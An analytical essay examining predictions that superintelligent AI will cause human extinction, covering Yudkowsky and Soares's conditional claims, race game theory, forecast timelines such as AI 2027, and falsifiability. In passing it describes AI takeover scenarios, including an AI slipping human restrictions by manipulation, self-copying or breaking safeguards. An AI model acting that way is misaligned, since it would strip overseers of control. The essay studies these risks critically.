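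Critics sometimes treat the prediction as unconditional. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the authors as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. This reading has some basis. Kraus reports that the book expects superintelligence to "predictably be developed at some point", because companies are trying to build it, AI could speed up the research, and no law of physics prevents it. Soares told Raskin that whenever one approach to AI stalls, researchers invent another.

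But these two predictions don't imply that extinction is inevitable. The thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like present methods and understanding. If people waited a century and learned how to align it first, superintelligence would still arrive as predicted, but the thesis wouldn't apply. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hope for something like this. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that a monitoring regime can't last forever and suggests that making humans smarter could help solve alignment. The word "inevitably" therefore misrepresents the book's argument, though it comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

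### What the authors expect

"I expect to die from this," Soares told Raskin, calling it his top guess. He told The Spectator that someone born today probably has a better chance of dying by AI than of graduating from high school, and RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025) reports the same view. If he means that AI would kill them before they could graduate, and if nearly everyone who lives long enough graduates, this implies a chance of roughly one half or more within about 18 years. If superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone, a 53% chance that somebody builds it in that time would be enough to make the chance of death one half. That is far below the 99.5% that Yudkowsky once gave a reporter.

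*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, uses a different "if" from the one in the book's title. It says that people's loved ones will very probably die "if the international community doesn't intervene". A podcast introduction, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), similarly summarizes the book as predicting almost certain extinction if humanity stays on its present path. Both claims are stronger than the title because they assume that somebody will build superintelligence unless governments prevent it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could accept the title but reject these claims.

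Yudkowsky was at his most pessimistic in a post on April 1, 2022, which Kraus describes as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke. He announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable". If the more cautious laboratories held back, he expected a less cautious one to destroy the world about a year later. Kraus finds that his pessimism has remained stable since then, so the post's date is a poor reason to ignore it.

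Taken literally, "unattainable" means that nothing people do could secure survival. Yet most of the post is advice about what to do. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the dignity of an action by how much it improves humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On this scale, any doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the first change would save humanity about one time in 10,000 and the second about one time in six.

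It would be fairer to accuse Yudkowsky of despair than of fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. He scores some actions higher than others, which a fatalist would have no reason to do. He also said that dying with dignity did not mean giving up the fight, and he warned against desperate or unethical schemes because he thought they wouldn't work.

Some readers who shared his aims disliked the slogan for that reason. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival, but objects that "dying with dignity" is too depressing to help with that. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one, so the alternative slogan describes the same bad position but draws attention to the ways out of it.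 A host of the podcast Bankless later asked Yudkowsky about another slogan, transcribed as "We've given up hope, but not the fight," which the host thought came from an executive director of MIRI.

### Reasons for hope

By 2025 Soares sounded more hopeful, at least about politics. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) writes that private meetings with elected officials convinced him people were ready to hear the message. He told Yudkowsky that the time was right, and they wrote the book. The supplement's short answer to "Is the situation hopeless?" is "No."

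*Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that governments already restrict many technologies. Private companies can't enrich uranium without oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and every American state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam. Its authors think that governments regulate far too much, and that the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones. But they say it would be absurd to obstruct medicine and housing and not a technology that would kill everyone. AI Frontiers reports that they also take encouragement from how humanity got through the Cold War and dealt with the damage to the ozone layer.

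These examples show that governments can slow a technology down. They are weaker evidence that governments can stop one everywhere, which the authors consider necessary because they think a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries have nuclear weapons despite decades of effort to limit their spread. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were easier to give up because industry found substitutes and nobody expected the chemicals to make their owners the most powerful people on Earth. This disagreement is about the chance that someone builds superintelligence, which would not be in question if extinction were fated.

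### No divine plan

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and stopped believing in God long ago. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), he writes that part of him kept assuming that human extinction was "not allowed". He invented a thought experiment to rid himself of this optimism.

Yudkowsky uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbors. In principle, such a grid could contain thinking beings. If someone ran it on a computer and the beings suffered horribly, a good God could step in and change the computer. But Yudkowsky asks only what would follow mathematically from a given starting position and the rules, and even God can't change that. In such a world a tyrant could torture innocent people and live happily ever after, because none of the rules prevents it. Yudkowsky thinks we live in such a world.

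Yudkowsky also finds a hidden belief in providence among nonreligious people. He says that Karl Marx believed in a "Divine Plan" without God, and that others trust democracy or technology never to lead to anything really terrible. His main example is the argument that the Second World War would have happened in much the same way if Hitler had become an architect. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence is against this, and that people believe it mostly because it seems wrong for millions of lives to depend on which sperm fertilized an egg.

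In a 2024 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in six steps, calls this rejection of providence "deep atheism". A deep atheist distrusts nature and intelligence as well as God, and so doesn't expect a superintelligence to be good just because it is intelligent. Soares, who grew up Catholic, has a similar outlook. He told Raskin that he doesn't believe in God or an afterlife, and he dismissed the suggestion that an approaching end of the world might change his mind.

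However, a neutral universe doesn't favor extinction either. If nothing forbids human extinction, people should take the possibility seriously, but they still need an argument to go from "possible" to "99% likely". And someone who thinks a world war depended on one man's career should expect the race to superintelligence to depend on accidents too, such as a president's temperament or a frightening failure in a laboratory. Yudkowsky's view of history makes an unconditional 99.5% harder to defend, because he would need some reason to think this part of history, unlike the 1930s, will end the same way whoever is in charge.

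### Does competition take the place of fate?

Competition between developers might be such a reason. The Spectator says the leaders of AI companies are probably telling themselves that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will, and it calls this a strong argument. If they're right, no individual's good sense could save humanity. If ten developers could build superintelligence, and each independently had a 90% chance of deciding not to, the chance that all ten would refrain would be only 0.9^10, or about 35%.

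The outcome still isn't fated, because it depends on all the developers' decisions together, even though any one developer's decision may make little difference. The 35% figure also depends on developers deciding independently, which a treaty is meant to prevent.

The near-certain prediction also changes the incentive to race for anyone who believes it. Two rival powers might each value winning the race at 1, the present situation at 0.6, the other side winning at 0.3 and extinction at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average value either power can expect from each choice.

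| Risk that superintelligence kills everyone | Choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Build | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 20% | Refrain | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 95% | Build | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 95% | Refrain | 0.60 | 0.015 |

At a risk of 20%, each power does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and expect 0.52, although each would get 0.60 if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 95%, neither power wants to build if the other refrains. With these values, the incentive changes at 40%.

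*Can a technology really be stopped?* makes a similar point without the numbers. It argues that nobody can use the power of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and that people who think the race is unstoppable have usually failed to understand this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that stopping the race isn't unrealistic if world leaders come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. It still calls for monitoring and enforcement, because some governments might not believe this. The table suggests another reason for monitoring. Even at 95%, a power that expects its rival to build does slightly better by building too, so each needs a way to check that the other isn't building.

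On this view, developers race because they are mistaken, and would stop if they realized it. Extinction is therefore avoidable, but only if nearly every powerful government accepts a claim that few AI researchers accept. Leaders who put the risk at 10% or 20%, as many worried researchers do, might reasonably keep racing.

### Jonah's forty days

If people can still prevent the predicted extinction, the prediction isn't apocalyptic in Buber's sense. It could still be a prophecy, since some biblical prophecies, such as Jeremiah's warnings, were conditional. Jonah told Nineveh it would be overthrown and stated no condition, yet God spared the city when its people repented, so the wording of a prophecy is a poor guide to whether its outcome can be avoided.

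God sends Jonah to the city of Nineveh, where he announces that it will be overthrown in forty days. He mentions no condition. The people believe him and begin to fast. Their king puts on sackcloth and orders everyone to give up violence, on the chance that God will relent. God does relent, and Jonah is furious. He complains that he first ran away from the mission because he knew that God was merciful and would probably spare the city.

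According to a test in Deuteronomy, God did not send a prophet whose prediction doesn't come true. Jonah would fail this test, although God had sent him. The people of Nineveh understood his prediction better than a literal reader would, because they took it as conditional even though he stated no condition.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask to be read in a similar way. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that their title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend knows that this means "if you drink it", and that a brilliant doctor might just possibly find a cure.

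Stating the "if" wouldn't have made Jonah a forecaster, though, because he would still have been speaking on God's authority. The person who shouts about the poison has better grounds, because many people have died from that poison. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds depends on their argument about superintelligence, which is no stronger or weaker for including an "if".

The folklorist Daniel Wojcik uses the term "avertive apocalypticism" for the belief that the end is imminent but that people can prevent it. He has studied, for example, the followers of Veronica Lueken, a New York housewife who from 1970 reported messages from the Virgin Mary about a coming world war and a fiery comet. Her followers believed that enough prayer and repentance could hold off these punishments or make them milder.

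Anyone who thinks that superintelligence is near and would kill everyone, but that governments can stop it, fits Wojcik's category. Many campaigners against nuclear weapons fit it too, so belonging to the category doesn't show that a fear is unfounded. Someone who is trying to prevent the end is neither resigned to it nor looking forward to it, though critics often use "apocalyptic" to suggest one or the other.

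Avertive movements do have an excuse that other apocalyptic movements lack. When the end doesn't come, their members can say that their efforts worked.

### Announcing doom in order to prevent it

Some philosophers, including Hans Jonas, have defended this way of talking about disaster. Jonas, who was born in Germany and worried about the power of modern technology, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of bliss. He thought nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even for a very large prize. He also believed that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, a method he called the heuristics of fear. He thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists because things turned out better than they had predicted, since their warnings may have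 caused the better outcome.

Jonas's rule is about how to act when predictions are uncertain. It doesn't make the gloomy predictions any more likely to be true, and somebody with a p(doom) of 5% could follow it. It can also support conflicting actions. If one person predicts that AI will destroy humanity and another predicts that humanity will die of a plague that AI could have stopped, the rule alone doesn't determine which prediction to act on.

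Günther Anders, who devoted much of his life to warning about the atomic bomb, thought people had become able to cause effects too large for them to imagine. He wrote that he and those like him were apocalyptic only in order to be wrong. In his version of the Flood story, nobody has listened to Noah's warnings, so he goes out dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. He is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah and offers to help build the ark, so that his prediction will turn out to be false.

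Soares also wants to be wrong. He told Raskin that his neck was "all the way out" and that he hoped it would get chopped off. In this he is much more like Anders and the prophets Buber admired than like Jonah, who was angry when Nineveh survived.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has built a theory on Anders's story. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying", he argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't really believe it. He thinks the usual way of picturing time is partly to blame, and he offers an alternative that he calls projected time. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

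1. People usually think of the past as fixed and of the future as a set of branches. A catastrophe lies on one branch, and they intend to take another.
2. If they expect to succeed, then the catastrophe will never happen. It is hard to be afraid of something that will never happen, so they put off doing anything about it.
3. In projected time, people treat the future as fixed too. They look for a future that, if everybody believed in it, would lead them to do the very things that bring it about.
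4. This is easy when the future is attractive. After the Second World War, French planners published targets for economic growth, and companies that believed in the growth invested enough to produce it.
5. It is harder with a catastrophe. If people believe it is certain and therefore prevent it, their belief was false. If they believe it is impossible, they may relax and let it happen.
6. The future that Dupuy recommends is therefore one in which people avoid the catastrophe, *barring an accident*. The possibility of an accident keeps them afraid, and their fear keeps the accident unlikely.

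Nuclear deterrence is his main example of the last step. Each side stays careful because war remains possible, and the occasional narrow escape reminds everyone of that possibility.

A toy model makes the idea clearer, although Dupuy doesn't think of the possible accident as an ordinary probability. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 60% if nobody believes in it, and falls as people come to believe in it:

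actual risk = 0.6 × (1 − believed risk)

If everyone thinks the risk is 95%, they take such strong precautions that it falls to 3%, but if everyone thinks it is zero, it rises to 60%. A forecast of 37.5% is the only one that stays true after everyone accepts it.

In this model, an unconditional prediction that catastrophe is 95% likely can be right only while most people don't believe it. A prediction about what would happen if someone built superintelligence doesn't have this problem, because a worldwide ban would make superintelligence less likely to be built but wouldn't change what it would do if it were.

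### A successful warning looks false

Even a well-meant warning from Jonas's alarmists looks like a false alarm if people heed it and the disaster doesn't happen. In the late 1990s, programmers spent enormous sums repairing software that stored years as two digits, which they feared would fail on January 1, 2000. Very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much danger, but they can at least compare organizations that did a lot of repairs with others that did few.

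No such comparison is possible with superintelligence, because if the prediction is right, one mistake anywhere kills everyone. Suppose a worldwide ban holds for a century. Yudkowsky's admirers could say he had saved humanity, and his critics could say he had deprived it of a hundred years of medical progress. Humanity's survival would not help to decide between them, because both sides would have expected people to survive if nobody built superintelligence. Without a ban, people might eventually find out who was right, but if it was Yudkowsky, they would die soon afterward.

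### Does Soares mean it?

Dupuy's approach invites the suspicion that people who announce doom to prevent it may not believe what they say. Soares insists that he does. In *A case for courage* he urges people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe, and in the comments he suggests they test themselves by asking whether they have plainly named the key issue, rather than whether they have caused as much concern as they could. People fail this test if they think superintelligence is the pressing danger but talk about terrorists with biological weapons because it sounds more respectable, or if they think the danger is large but argue that even a tiny chance of extinction would deserve attention.

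People can pass this test without being nearly certain. One commenter strongly agreed with Soares about speaking plainly but rejected the book's thesis. The commenter said plainly that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives reasons besides honesty for discussing extinction openly. He argues that listeners notice when somebody builds a case on secondary concerns, and that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop superintelligence. He had advised friends drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill mainly required companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks this may have looked suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for so little.

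So Soares believes that candor is both right and effective, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which motive comes first. The best evidence of sincerity may be the post about death with dignity. Dupuy's method requires a picture of the future that is frightening enough to make people act but hopeful enough to make acting seem worthwhile. Someone choosing words for their effect would probably not have announced that survival was unattainable, especially to the people most likely to work on the problem.

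Sincerity affects what other people can learn from the claim. If Soares really is 95% sure, that is some evidence of how the problem looks to someone who has studied it for years. If he had chosen the figure for its effect, it would show only what he wanted people to do. Sincerity also matters if he changes his mind. If new research convinced him that superintelligence had only a 30% chance of killing everyone, a follower of Jonas in his position could go on emphasizing doom, since a 30% chance of extinction is well worth preventing. Soares, by his own standard, would have to tell people that he no longer thought everyone would probably die.

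He is less strict about exact numbers. In the same comments on *A case for courage*, he complains that people get lost in "turf wars" over whether AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone or "only" about 25%. He would prefer that people who lean towards 90% not sound hesitant just to avoid seeming overconfident to those who say 25%. This is sensible advice for someone who wants the race to stop, since both groups may want that. But a listener who hears only the shared alarm won't learn that most people who are worried about AI expect humanity to survive.

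## How near is the end said to be?

Someone can be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone without knowing when anybody will build it, just as most people are sure they will die without knowing the year. The argument for doom is about an AI's goals and powers, so it doesn't provide a date, which has to come from evidence about how fast AI is improving. But a warning with a near date gets more attention than one without, so speakers have a reason to prefer near dates whatever the evidence.

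### What the claimants say about dates

Yudkowsky usually declines to name a year. In 2024 he told the Guardian that the time left looked more like five years than fifty. That is hard to prove wrong, since even an end in 2045, 21 years later, would be closer to five than to fifty. MIRI gives a similarly wide range for the arrival of AI more capable than any human. Its researchers would be "uncomfortable ruling out" the next year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

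Soares was more definite in October 2026. When a podcast host asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, but this is weak evidence of when he expects the end, because anyone who expects the world to end before they retire has no reason to save for retirement, even if it is decades away.

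The closest Yudkowsky has come to setting a deadline is a bet he made with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017. Caplan paid him $100 up front, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

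The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected to be dead by 2030. Ignoring interest, he would profit on average only if the chance of doom by then was above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, the threshold would fall to about 35%. He had another motive, too. Caplan had won all his public bets, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this talent to save the world. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan treats the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

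A second bet, reported in Caplan's (2026) *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is more informative. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. With less than four years to go, this amounts to borrowing at about 19% a year or more above inflation. That makes financial sense only if Colbourn puts the chance of doom by 2030 close to one half, though he may have wanted to make a point. Caplan adds that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. But someone with a p(doom) of 20% would expect to lose money on such loans, and someone trying to prevent the disaster might prefer to spend the time working on that.

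### What is supposed to happen in 2027?

The best-known date in the debate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, attaches probabilities to its dates, most of which refer to what AI will be able to do. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the version that ends badly, it kills everyone three years later, in 2030, when its factories and solar panels have spread so far that humans are in the way.

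In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks even this is much too fast. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization would take a long time, however clever the machines were. This objection applies only to the three years after the 2027 date, not to the date itself.

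The authors thought superintelligence would probably arrive after 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one. His median, the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance, had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged up to the early 2030s. The mode can easily be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. The post recommends reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one, which means the authors saw about a four in five chance of slower progress.

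Several newspapers nevertheless reported that the group was confident about 2027. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected these reports, stating that the group "cannot confidently predict a specific year". The error was partly understandable, since the scenario's title includes a specific year.

### The forecasts of November 2026

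Ten months later the same group had moved much closer to the newspapers' version. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

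Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

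Other trends pointed the same way. METR also tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised their estimates of how quickly this length doubles (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo shortened his from 5.5 months to 4, so task length would grow about eightfold a year instead of four and a half times. He also moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028.

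But the group has also made mistakes in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's report contradicted roughly this assumption eleven months later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The November update relies heavily on estimates from inside one company, and the group published it in a hurry and couldn't determine why its model had been wrong. The evidence supports a substantial chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but since the group was this surprised in November, it could be surprised again within months.

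In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that people use "timelines" for the time until different events, including AI taking over AI research, humans losing the ability to change course, AI visibly taking charge, and everyone being physically dead. Between them, the dates that circulated in the autumn of 2026 refer to most of these events.

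| Who | Event | Chance and period |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace human AI researchers | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | the same | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports | AI takeover | possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Buck Shlegeris | death, enslavement or upheaval that ends normal life | "maybe 20%" within a year |
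| Nate Soares | humanity is gone | more than 50% within ten years |

Only the last row is a forecast of extinction, and it has the longest period.

Journalists easily mix up the events and dates when they repeat them. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He gave no date in that sentence. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, introduces this as the odds for "the next year or so" and also attributes Shlegeris's 20% to Christiano, apparently by mistake.

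### How a yearly risk adds up

Shlegeris's 20% also covers disasters that most people could survive. But suppose someone put the risk of extinction itself at 20% a year, and the risk stayed the same for ten years. The chance of extinction within that time would be:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

After fourteen years, the cumulative risk would pass 95%. So a person who assigns a moderate probability to doom next year can be nearly certain of it in the long run, if the yearly risk never falls.

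The yearly risk would probably fall, though. A forecaster who says 20% may be unsure how hard alignment is. They might think it equally likely that alignment is easy and the risk is zero, or that it is hard and the risk is 40% a year. The risk for the first year is then 20%, but the risk over ten years is only about 50%, because the disaster never happens if alignment is easy. Each year of survival would also make it more likely that alignment is easy, and people might learn to control AI or stop building it. Shlegeris himself has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, so he evidently doesn't expect a takeover risk of 20% every year.

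### What would surviving to 2030 show?

Critics often ask when the pessimists would admit they were wrong. The Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famines that never came and still maintained at 90 that he had only got the dates wrong. It predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date after which he would concede.

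For anyone who does give dates, probability theory determines how much a missed one should count. Suppose someone thinks doom is 95% likely and puts half of that, 47.5%, before 2030. The other 47.5% lies after 2030, and there is a 5% chance that doom never comes. If humanity reaches 2030, the first part drops out, and the chance of doom becomes:

0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90

So this person can honestly still be 90% sure of doom on January 1, 2030. Someone who started at 20% and also put half of it before 2030 would drop to 11%. Survival halves the odds of doom for both of them, but the first person's odds only fall from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. That person would have to live through five such deadlines before thinking survival more likely than not.

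How much survival should lower a 95% estimate of extinction depends on how the person spreads that probability over time. If they had put nine tenths of it before 2030, surviving to 2030 should cut their estimate to about 66%. A forecaster who stresses how little time is left therefore risks more of their credibility, or ought to. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2030, however, survival is evidence only against the predicted date.

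In 2025 Valentine, a longtime member of the rationalist community around the website Less Wrong, published a post called *Consider chilling out in 2028*. It proposes that if the situation feels much the same in 2028, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine calls this a "stop loss order", after the instruction investors give in advance to sell a share if it falls to a certain price, so that they don't have to decide during a crisis. A friend had compared talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine suspected that in 2028 people would again say that superhuman AI was a little further off than they had thought, but just around the corner.

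The first commenter replied that the proposal "feels kind of backwards". Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and hardly anyone expected something terrible by 2028, so finding everyone alive and well that year would be no evidence against them. The commenter was right about this, because Valentine, like the newspapers, had mistaken the date of one unusually fast scenario for the view of a whole community.

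The November forecasts make 2028 a better year for checking the predicted dates than it was when Valentine chose it. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed development, AI Futures' main forecast will have failed. If governments or companies do slow development, admirers of *AI 2027* can say it worked as a warning. Valentine anticipated this and asked them to decide beforehand how they would tell a successful warning from a mistaken forecast.

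### The appeal of living near an ending

In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the literary critic Frank Kermode tries to explain why people keep expecting the end soon. He argues that people live in the middle of history, without seeing how it began or how it will turn out, and that stories about the end of the world give history the shape of a plot. He compares this to the way people hear a clock's identical ticks as "tick-tock", with a beginning and an end.

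Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, applies the idea to Yudkowsky, whose brother died at 19, and concludes that Yudkowsky's real subject has always been death. Wennerberg suspects that safety researchers get some pleasure from imagining themselves in a glorious last battle, and points out that even the future AI Futures prefers, in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040, includes an "End Of The World Party".

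None of this shows whether the dates are wrong. A grieving person can be right about a danger, and Watkins admits not knowing whether AI will one day kill everyone. But if people choose dates because they want to live near an ending, the predicted end should stay about the same number of years away as time passes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary, and its title also describes an approaching event without giving a year.

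Kokotajlo has given enough dates for a rough check. The AI Futures Project lists the medians he gave up to 2022, and the later ones come from its other posts.

| When he gave it | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 1 |

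The entries refer to different events. The one from November 2020, for example, is for the point of no return, and the last is for superhuman AI researchers. Still, he doesn't seem to be moving the date back as each year passes. The dates he has predicted since late 2020 fall within a few years of each other, and those years are now close, so events should soon show whether he was right.

A near date is a finding when the forecaster names the event, shows the measurements behind the date and would move it later if they changed. The November forecast of superhuman AI researchers meets that standard, whether or not it comes true. A date chosen for its effect on the audience is a device. Planning for an early date can be sensible, as when a town prepares for the earliest hour a hurricane might arrive, but officials should then say that it is the earliest hour, not the expected one. The title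 of *AI 2027* was partly a device in this sense. The year stayed because Kokotajlo thought it the most likely one, but also, according to the announcement, "because it would be annoying to change".

Near dates for extinction itself are harder to classify as forecast or prophecy. Researchers can extend a graph of coding ability to 2027, but they have no such data on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone or how long it would take. When Soares says that humanity probably has less than a decade, the data support at most his timing for the arrival of superintelligence. The rest of his estimate depends on the argument about what a superintelligence would do, and a near date doesn't strengthen that argument.

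## Does new evidence change the claim?

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but people who make the near-certain claim may never learn whether they were right. The claim remains untested if nobody builds superintelligence, and if somebody does build it and the claim is right, no one will survive to record the result.

If somebody builds superintelligence, people could record the outcome only if humanity survives. Survival would count against the claim, so the claim is falsifiable in principle, and anyone who had put extinction at 99% would have been badly wrong. But MIRI makes its claim about superintelligence built with anything like "the field's current technical understanding or methods". Suppose a company builds a friendly superintelligence in 2030. Its engineers will surely have used some techniques that didn't exist in 2026, and a defender of the claim could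 say that humanity survived because of those techniques. To prevent this, the claimants would have to say in advance how large a change in methods takes a system outside the claim.

Building a superintelligence is a terrible way to test the prediction, so it matters whether anything people can observe earlier should make them more or less confident in it.

### Can anyone test it safely?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what sort of investigation could show that AI will kill everyone. They take no position on whether it will. Their hypothesis is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It is weak because it covers only an AI with unlimited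 power to pursue its goal, which real AI may never come close to having.

Nobody should test this hypothesis directly. Indirect experiments usually require more powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one. That leaves theoretical models. Kovarik and colleagues use a story about a rocket to explain what a useful model would need. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can be quite inaccurate and still help them assess Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in it.

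They then go through a typical argument for extinction in the same way, and find that a useful model would have to meet four conditions:

- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, can't be basic parts of the model. If the AI simply chooses between an action labeled "help" and another labeled "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying human values.
- The AI can take apart or alter almost anything around it.
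- Some outcomes in the model represent human extinction.
- The AI has a way around the restrictions people place on it, such as manipulating others, copying itself, breaking the physical safeguards or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

A model of the Earth inside the computer game Minecraft, for example, would meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. To prove anything, experts would also have to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for some kinds of poker. But each of the four conditions makes a model harder to solve, and the real world, which meets all of them, is far too complicated to solve. If theory is too hard and experiments are too dangerous, extinction by AI may be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

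This excuses the claimants for lacking a decisive experiment, but it doesn't supply the evidence one would have provided. Anyone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would be safe faces the same difficulty. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that researchers might divide the question into smaller ones and study those separately. One such question is whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intended, and some evidence about it already exists. The critics mainly object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat that evidence.

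### Does every result fit the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) of holding a theory that only explains data afterwards. The three have an obvious interest in the answer, and begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a murderous superintelligence, so they ask for predictions about weaker systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and have since maintained that their theory fits whatever happened.

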